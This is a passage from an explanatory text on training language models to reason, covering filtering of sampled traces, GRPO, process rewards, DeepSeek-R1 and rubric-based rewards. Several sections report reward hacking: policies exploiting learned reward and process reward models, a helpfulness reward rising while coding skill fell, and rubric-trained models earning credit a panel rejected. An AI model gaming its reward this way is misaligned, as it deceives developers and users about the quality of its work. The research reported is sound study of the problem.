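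The simplest remedy is to sample more. With 100 attempts instead of four, the chance of a usable trace for the 1 percent problem rises from 4 to 63 percent. According to *DART-Math*, models can correctly solve more than 99 percent of a 500-problem MATH test set given enough attempts. Making that many attempts at every problem is wasteful, so *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples in stages: two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved, and 100 more at those that remain. A problem with a 1 percent success rate then has about a 68 percent chance of entering the data, while most problems with a 25 percent success rate need no more than 12 attempts.

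Drawing more samples brings hard problems into the training data but does not balance it. In 100 attempts at each problem, a model produces about 25 correct solutions to one it solves 25 percent of the time, and only about one to a problem it solves 1 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem, which would reduce that ratio from 25:1 to about 10:1. A cap also changes what the training maximises. If p is the model's probability of solving a problem and every solved problem had equal weight, the gradient would be that of log p instead of p, so an improvement from 1 to 2 percent would count as much as one from 25 to 50 percent.

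Hints can help where sampling finds no correct solution, as rationalisation did in STaR. But Singh and colleagues found in early trials that hints produced many more traces with right answers and wrong reasoning, so they didn't use hints. A developer can also use the unsolved problems for reinforcement learning, which needs an answer but no trace. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on correct traces from a larger one. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems, plus those the larger model had failed but the smaller one could solve within eight attempts after fine-tuning.

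### What the wrong traces are worth

Filtering discards every wrong trace, and on hard problems most traces are wrong. Full reinforcement learning uses the wrong traces too. GRPO, the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1*, has the model write a group of traces for each problem and subtracts the group's average reward, called the baseline, from each trace's reward. On a problem the model gets right 25% of the time, a right trace gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, before GRPO rescales both. At 95%, where the model has little left to learn, a right trace gets only 0.05. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the same kind of update with a baseline of zero, so every right trace gets a weight of 1.

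The baseline's effects cancel on average, so it would make no difference with unlimited fresh samples, but they do not cancel with only four or eight. If the model already solves the apple problem every time, a filter keeps all its attempts and makes the wordings that happened to be sampled more likely, although there is nothing to improve. With a baseline, all the weights are zero and the model does not change.

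Discarding wrong traces makes training more stable. As the probability of a wrong trace approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so giving the trace a negative weight lets the objective rise without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that removing these traces gives the objective an upper limit, which is why STaR and ReST-EM are stable even on old samples.

Experiments that train on only right or only wrong traces have had mixed results. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that reinforcing right traces reduces the variety of a model's outputs, while penalising wrong ones moves probability to alternatives that the model was already fairly likely to produce. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on either kind alone gave most of the gain from using both on tasks where the model was already strong, but right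 traces were more dependable on tasks where it was weak. This makes sense because penalising a wrong trace helps only if some of its probability moves to right ones.

Wrong traces can also be used to train a verifier, a separate model that judges solutions. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of sampling with LLaMA 2 models, fine-tuned the generator on the right solutions, and trained a verifier on pairs of right and wrong ones. The verifier then picked the best of 64 candidate solutions to each test problem. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in programming than with earlier self-training and verification methods. Some of the advantage over plain self-training comes from sampling 64 solutions per problem instead of one.

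### Step labels without graders

A wrong trace often contains several good steps, so *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) argues that penalising the whole trace is wasteful. OpenAI and DeepMind had paid people to find the first bad step. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated its position by sampling instead.

They cut a solution off after a given step and had a model, the "completer", finish it N times. The step's soft score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard score is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. For the apples, suppose seven of eight continuations from "23 − 20 = 3" end in 9. The soft score is then 0.875 and the hard score is 1. If none of the eight continuations from the mistaken step "3 + 6 = 8" ends in 9, both scores are 0.

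The score measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. It may be too low if a weak completer fails after a correct step, or too high if a strong one notices an error and recovers. Recoveries especially affect the hard score, because a single lucky continuation is enough to mark a step as correct. The researchers labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that the hard score matched their labels 86 percent of the time at N = 4. As N grew, the hard score matched less often, while the soft score kept getting closer to the human labels.

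With N = 8, the team labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained a process reward model on the hard scores. Choosing among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reached 47.0 percent on MATH, compared with 45.3 percent for an outcome reward model and 45.4 percent for a majority vote. The automatic labels also gave better results on MATH than the human labels in PRM800K, but the comparison was not quite fair. The automatic dataset was four times larger, and the human labels were for solutions by GPT-4, whereas the test used solutions by open models. The researchers acknowledge both differences and say that the effect of noise in their labels remains unclear.

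They also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues had tried this with human labels and found it no better than using an outcome reward model, but here it did better. Mistral-7B, an open model, rose from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH with rewards for each step, compared with 31.3 percent with an outcome reward model and 29.9 percent with rejection sampling. Rejection sampling may have helped so little partly because Mistral-7B had already trained on data made in a similar way.

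### When filtering keeps up with full reinforcement learning

If filtering approximates reinforcement learning, the approximation should be closer when the samples come from a more recent version of the model. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering in favourable conditions. It drew on about 860,000 mathematics problems, and in every iteration the current model wrote four new traces for each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests. The corrected version of filtering reweights traces to account for changes in the model since it wrote them, and limits the size of those weights.

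| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Filtering | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Filtering with correction | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

At first, the model even learned faster with corrected filtering than with GRPO. After about 100 iterations, its progress slowed because its traces had become too similar to produce new solutions, and GRPO overtook corrected filtering.

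Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO outperformed REINFORCE, which in their version rewarded right traces with 1 and wrong ones with −1. The biggest improvement came from dropping every problem whose samples were all wrong. GRPO does this automatically because it weights each sample by how far its reward is from the average for that problem, and this difference is zero when all the rewards are equal. Some of the benefit credited to GRPO's mathematics therefore comes from filtering. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly concludes, by algebra, that with rewards of 0 and 1 and under common assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, with wrong samples included at negative weight.

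Chaudhry tested much less favourable conditions, with at most 100 training problems and only one batch of samples from the base model to filter. GRPO beat filtering by 8 to 11 points on new problems, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for filtering on each set of training problems and only one for GRPO. Filtering barely changed the base model's accuracy of 67.3 percent. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where filtering left the least data. GRPO raised accuracy on those problems from 29 percent to as much as 58 percent.

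Chaudhry also ran three rounds of filtering, each with samples from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, or about 30 percent. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong traces, its 300 refreshes of the samples, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples, and the experiment does not separate these. It also covers only one kind of problem and one small model. It did not cap the number of traces per problem, and a cap might have helped filtering most on the hard problems.

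The two studies are compatible, since filtering came close to GRPO with many problems and new samples at every iteration, and fell well behind with few problems and old samples. Sampling at every iteration already requires much of the machinery of reinforcement learning, so filtering saves the most effort when it reuses old samples, which is where Chaudhry found it weakest. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) nevertheless defends training on a fixed set of samples. It reports competitive results on hard reasoning tests and notes that in online training, every change of settings means generating all the samples again.

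Developers also filter the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning to build datasets. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, describes training specialist models with GRPO, then fine-tuning a single model on all their successful traces. DeepSeek had already done something similar on a larger scale, using about 600,000 filtered reasoning traces to train DeepSeek-R1.

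## Reinforcement learning on the final answer

The human solutions in GSM8K take two to eight steps, and the models trained on them wrote similar solutions. In 2024 and 2025, developers began running reinforcement learning on final answers for thousands of updates, and the models' reasoning traces grew to thousands of tokens and included many checks, abandoned attempts and changes of plan. Nobody had written such traces for the models to imitate, and the reward depended almost entirely on the final answer.

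### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, the full o1 model solved 74.4 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 9.3 percent. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for the reinforcement learning and as o1 used more for each answer. According to OpenAI, o1 learned during training to correct its own mistakes and to drop approaches that were not working.

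OpenAI left out almost everything another developer would need, including which algorithm it used, what problems it trained the model on, how it computed the reward, and whether people wrote any traces for the model to start from. It also hid the raw traces from users, showing them a model-written summary instead, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, explained part of the motivation three weeks later in a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Asking a model to think step by step helped, but the reasoning it produced was short and unreliable. Better training text was hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Researchers hoped that a model could instead develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

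Another OpenAI researcher went further in a launch video, saying that the obvious approach is to train on thinking that people have written out, but that a model that hones its own chains through reinforcement learning "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". Nathan Lambert, the lead author of *Tülu 3*, quotes the remark in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, and automatic captions of the video on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, match it almost word for word. The announcement doesn't make this comparison, so the remark is one researcher's recollection, not a published result.

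Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI trained o1. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists four ways OpenAI might have used a verifier: to filter finished traces, to score individual steps, to guide a search through possible next steps, or to join wrong and right attempts into one trace that appears to correct itself. Lambert argued for a simpler explanation, with no search or per-step rewards, in which most of the training signal came from problems with checkable answers. He had a small piece of evidence from training *Tülu 3* against a checker. When his team continued the training well past the point where it was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a trace.

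In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched o1 on the AIME and published its training recipe. The release showed that rewarding final answers could be enough, though it did not reveal how OpenAI had trained o1.

### GRPO

DeepSeek used GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in 2024. For each question, training goes through these steps:

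1. The model writes a group of G traces. DeepSeek used G = 16.
2. A checker gives each trace a reward r.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage A, which measures how much better or worse the trace did than the rest of its group.
4. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of trace i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G),

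where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 traces for the apple problem end in 9 and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct trace then gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The 4 positive weights and the 12 negative ones add up to zero. Every token in a trace shares the trace's advantage, so a useless remark in a correct trace becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered.

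With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on p, the share of traces in the group that are correct. A correct trace gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A single success among 16 therefore gets +3.87, and a single failure gets −3.87. If all 16 traces fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups contain no correct trace.

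The full objective, which training maximises, is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β · D,

where ρᵢ is the probability of trace i under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The two versions differ because generating traces is slow, so DeepSeek made 8,192 at a time, split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model once per batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the traces.

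The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a correct trace more likely brings no further gain once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and making a wrong trace less likely brings none once its probability falls to 0.8 times its old value. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low ε blocks the updates for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10. The ratio can then rise to 11, and the lower limit of −9 has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

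D is the penalty for drift, as in RLHF:

D = π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1,

where π is the trace's probability under the current model and π₀ its probability under a reference model. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. For a trace that has become twice as likely as under the reference, D is 0.19. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift without tying it to its starting point, which would have been a poor fit for a run meant to change the model a great deal.

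Most earlier RLHF work used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which takes its baseline from a second network called a value model. The value model predicts the reward that a partly written trace will earn. It is usually about as large as the model under training, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Long traces also make the reward harder to predict, because a model that revises its work may later contradict what it has written so far. In a DeepSeek test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO replaces the value model with the group average, which takes little computation to calculate but requires many traces per question.

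### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model was R1-Zero. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave it no advice on how to reason.

The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Each had an answer or a set of tests that a program could apply. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also used no learned reward model for reasoning, because it had seen that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit the flaws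 in such models.

Training ran for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 traces, 16 for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million. The model generated new traces every 16 steps, or about 650 times, whereas ReST-EM sampled three times on MATH. People supplied the questions and most of the answers but did not write or grade any traces.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and that a majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7 percent. The model learned to solve the easier MATH problems early. On the hardest of the five levels, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the course of training.

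Problems from the 2024 exam could have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledges that its method would miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after training. R1, the finished model that DeepSeek built from R1-Zero's output, solved 75 percent of those problems, and o1 solved 80 percent. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain most of the result.

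Traces grew longer throughout the run. DeepSeek capped them at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when it raised the limit to 65,536 and both accuracy and length jumped. Three experts listed words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words in the traces rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then went back over its steps.

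These counts are weaker evidence of a new way of reasoning than they may seem. A longer trace contains more of every common word, and the late surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the extra text was useful.

### Why the traces grew longer

Neither part of the reward depended on length or on checking. To see how checking can spread anyway, go back to the group of 16 traces with four correct answers. Suppose that four of the 16 traces happen to include a check of the working, and that such traces reach the right answer 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other 12. That gives 1.6 correct answers from the traces with a check and 2.4 from the rest, on average, for a total of four. With the weights calculated earlier, the average advantage of a trace with a check is

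0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58 = +0.35,

and that of a trace without one is −0.12. Traces with a check become more likely at every update, so the next group contains more of them. Some individual updates go the wrong way, when a careless trace succeeds by luck, but over millions of traces the difference adds up.

This works only if the model already checks its work sometimes. R1-Zero's base model had seen plenty of step-by-step reasoning in pretraining, some of it probably written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero generated its own traces, but people and earlier models had written text that contained many of their parts.

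DeepSeek tried to rule out one version of this explanation, that the base model had been trained on traces from other reasoning models. It applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model solved 22.3 percent of the 2024 AIME and 18.1 percent of the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model could therefore improve without long traces from o1-like models, though this one improved much less than R1-Zero.

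The size and quality of the base model matter too. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME and repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. Clear gains began with a 32-billion-parameter model. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, suggests that success depends on how well the base model handles the subject, not on size alone.

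In a long trace, a model can also build on and correct its earlier attempts, which it cannot do across many short, independent ones. On problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, the finished R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens and solved 61.8 percent. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7 percent. A majority vote over 64 independent attempts raised GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

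### The argument against human examples

DeepSeek deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model that imitates human reasoning inherits human biases, is limited by the quality of its examples, and never explores better routes that a person would not take. The paper adds that human-written solutions often omit reflection and verification. A written solution to the apple problem normally gives the subtraction and the addition, but leaves out the moment when the writer wondered whether "used 20 for lunch" meant adding or subtracting.

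The point about omission is convincing, and it is consistent with Parascandolo's remark about inner monologues. OpenAI asked the people who wrote GSM8K to explain their work as fully as they could, and still got tidy solutions only a few steps long. People write solutions to show a reader why an answer is right, and including their mistakes would make the explanation harder to follow.

The claim that human traces cap a model's performance is harder to assess. It holds for a model that only imitates, but reinforcement learning can improve a model that started with imitation, as *Tülu 3* showed on a small scale. R1-Zero reached a high level without human traces. To show that human traces would have held it back, DeepSeek would have needed a second run in which it fine-tuned the same base model on good human traces before the reinforcement learning, and it reports no such run.

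DeepSeek tried two more elaborate alternatives and abandoned both. The first was process reward models, which judge each step of the reasoning. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a value model guides a search through possible continuations. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a value model good enough to drive repeated improvement. Both methods had been among the leading guesses about how o1 worked. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not show that either method is unworkable.

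### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, its final summaries gave only the answer, and it was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek used it mainly to generate traces for a second model, R1. It trained R1 in four stages, and people were involved in most of them.

The first stage was a cold start, a small round of supervised fine-tuning to give the model a readable style. DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators then rewrote some in a natural, conversational style. A language model restyled many more, using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, cleaned up the formatting, wrote fuller summaries and translated mixed-language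 traces into the language of the question.

The annotators thus edited R1-Zero's reasoning rather than writing their own solutions. DeepSeek describes its motive for the editing as mainly commercial, because users find a first-person train of thought more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that it mostly reflects the company's design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

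The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the trace in one language.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect correct traces from the resulting model. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning traces, totaling about four billion tokens. They averaged roughly 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other tasks, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 generated a trace to go before the answer, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a model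 on the combined data.

In the last stage, DeepSeek ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. It again used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, and for the final 400 steps it added general requests with rewards from models of human preferences.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The scores below are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

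| Test | R1-Zero | After the cold start | After the first reinforcement learning | After the second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The cold start taught the model to follow instructions but lowered its scores by 19 points on the AIME and 30 on the CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small dataset. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then recovered most of the lost points on the AIME and about half on the CNMO, and hardly changed instruction following.

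DeepSeek started the second round of fine-tuning from DeepSeek-V3-Base, as it had the first, rather than from the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning. The final model could therefore learn from R1-Zero and the intermediate model only through text. After fine-tuning on that text, and before any reinforcement learning of its own, the base model solved 78.1 percent of the AIME problems, about the same as R1-Zero. The 2021 idea of teaching a model to reason by having it imitate worked solutions succeeded once long, filtered solutions from another model replaced the short human ones.

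R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on two of the tests, finishing 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points lower on the CNMO. Restyling the traces for human readers may have removed something useful, and DeepSeek does suggest that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond what people would think to write. The evidence from programming is mixed, because at the cold start scores rose on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces contest problems but fell on SWE-bench Verified and Aider, two tests of practical software work. Another possible reason is that R1 had less reinforcement learning, about 80 hours compared with 198 for R1-Zero on the same number of chips. The scores in the table are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

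### How the recipe has changed

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls *DeepSeek-R1* the first comprehensive study of training models to write long traces mainly through reinforcement learning, and describes how other researchers modified GRPO. GRPO averages over the tokens within each trace before it averages over traces, so a token in a 10,000-token trace counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token trace, and long wrong traces are penalized less per token. A later method averages over all the tokens together and, with some other changes, outperforms the original without making the model's outputs too alike. Another method, VAPO, also outperforms GRPO. It brings back PPO's value model, which GRPO had dropped to save computation, in a form suited to long traces.

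Later models have kept the order of R1's training stages more than the details of its algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained in a sequence much like R1's: a cold start on long traces, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a stage that fused different abilities, and general reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the common patterns it finds in open models: fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces alone, and merging the parameters of several finished models. DeepSeek used the second pattern to make small versions of R1. The list does not include R1-Zero's approach, which used no fine-tuning.

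*Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes a fairly standard version of this training from a year after R1. Mistral ran GRPO on a fine-tuned model, first on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and then on general requests, where a language model graded each response against a written list of criteria. Before the first stage, Mistral removed very easy and very hard problems, from which a model learns little under GRPO. It also raised the limit on output from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens, because a noticeable share of traces were cut off at the lower limit.

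In *DeepSeek-R1*, the length of the model's reasoning grew by itself, but DeepSeek now sets it deliberately. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained models for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and limits on how much text the model could handle. The highest level also begins with an instruction to document every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

*DeepSeek-V4* also changes how specialist models are combined. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each field, with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Its previous model then went through reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but V4 replaces that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines this as a method in which a student model writes its own responses and a teacher supervises them, so the student learns from the kind of text it produces. For each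 token, DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's across the entire vocabulary. This gives the student a detailed signal at every token, whereas GRPO gives one number for the whole trace. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that a shortcut that ignores the less likely tokens could lose more information with many teachers than with one. Distillation also requires every specialist to process the student's text, which adds computation.

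## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked by a program

A program can check an answer only if there is a definite result to test. Short stories, medical advice, research plans and mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose have no such result. For these tasks, developers still train models using preferences or one of several newer substitutes for a checker. In nearly all of these methods, a model grades the answers, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

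### Preference rewards in R1

In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and safety for only 400 of the 1,700 steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company made these rewards. For helpfulness, it collected 66,000 pairs of responses to requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play. The company's DeepSeek-V3 model chose between the responses in each pair. It was instructed to write its own answer first, then judge whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise. DeepSeek had the model judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, because judge models tend to favour a response for its position. It kept only pairs with a clear average difference between the responses. It also kept preferred and rejected responses about equally long overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour length. For safety, it assembled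 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

People set the standard for helpfulness only indirectly, through the judging instructions and what DeepSeek-V3 had learned from human text and feedback. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model also evaluated the reasoning.

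These rewards appear to have improved responses to open-ended requests more than training on reasoning problems did. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a GPT-4 model to compare responses to such requests. The first round of reinforcement learning, on reasoning problems, raised the AlpacaEval score from 50.1 to 55.8 percent but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of the last stage's gains may be an artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. But R1 also did well with human judges. A week after its release, it shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models.

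DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because longer training led to reward hacking. A figure in the paper shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. Tests revealed this decline, but no checker would have detected a similar one in the model's essays. DeepSeek calls large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open problem.

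### Noisy preferences and rare successes

A preference is easy to get for any pair of responses but contains little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between model responses. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second response, but it is unclear from the choice whether the name, the caveat or the fuller answer was the reason.

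More data averages out random noise in people's preferences, but not real disagreement between people. If people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, about 100 comparisons are enough to be fairly sure that most people prefer A. Suppose instead that 60 percent of people like short answers and 40 percent like long ones. The standard formula for fitting a reward model turns this into a difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of short answers. More comparisons make that estimate more precise, but a policy that simply maximises the reward still writes short answers for everyone.

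A checker clearly marks each attempt right or wrong, with occasional errors, but on very hard problems it scores nearly every attempt 0, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from. A reward model can always rank 16 bad essays, so the policy always gets a training signal, though that signal may push it in the wrong direction.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a vague standard, such as "good medical advice", with a list of items that a grader can judge separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own list of 7 to 20 items, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the grader. In the item-by-item version, the reward is

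r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the response satisfies item j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the item's weight. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9, which a response earned by avoiding the mistake.

A rubric for a condolence letter might check whether the letter names the person who died (essential), recalls something about them (important), offers specific help (optional) and avoids advice on how to grieve (a pitfall). A letter that satisfies only the first and last items scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. With a single item, such as "the final answer is 9", the formula gives the same reward as outcome reinforcement.

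Giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten worked slightly better than adding up scores for the individual items. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, a model trained on the single mark scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on marks given without a rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources for the standard, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

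| Training method | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Mark out of ten, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as those written by physicians if it had a good answer to work from. Expert answers were more useful for grading a model's answers than as text for it to imitate. However, the test, HealthBench, is scored with rubrics, which somewhat favours rubric training.

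In this method, whoever writes the rubric or the reference answer sets the standard. The method can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had a panel of three frontier models from different companies grade the same responses. The weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items, while the stronger one agreed on 92 percent of each.

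Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The most common mistake was to credit an item with two requirements when the response met only one. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising.

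The stronger grader did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, and less than 9 percent was for penalising errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. For example, the condolence letter could satisfy all four items and still be far too long.

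The panel's verdicts also come from models. Mahmoud and colleagues report a correlation between one-sided rubrics and worse answers, but they did not test whether adding more penalties would fix the problem.

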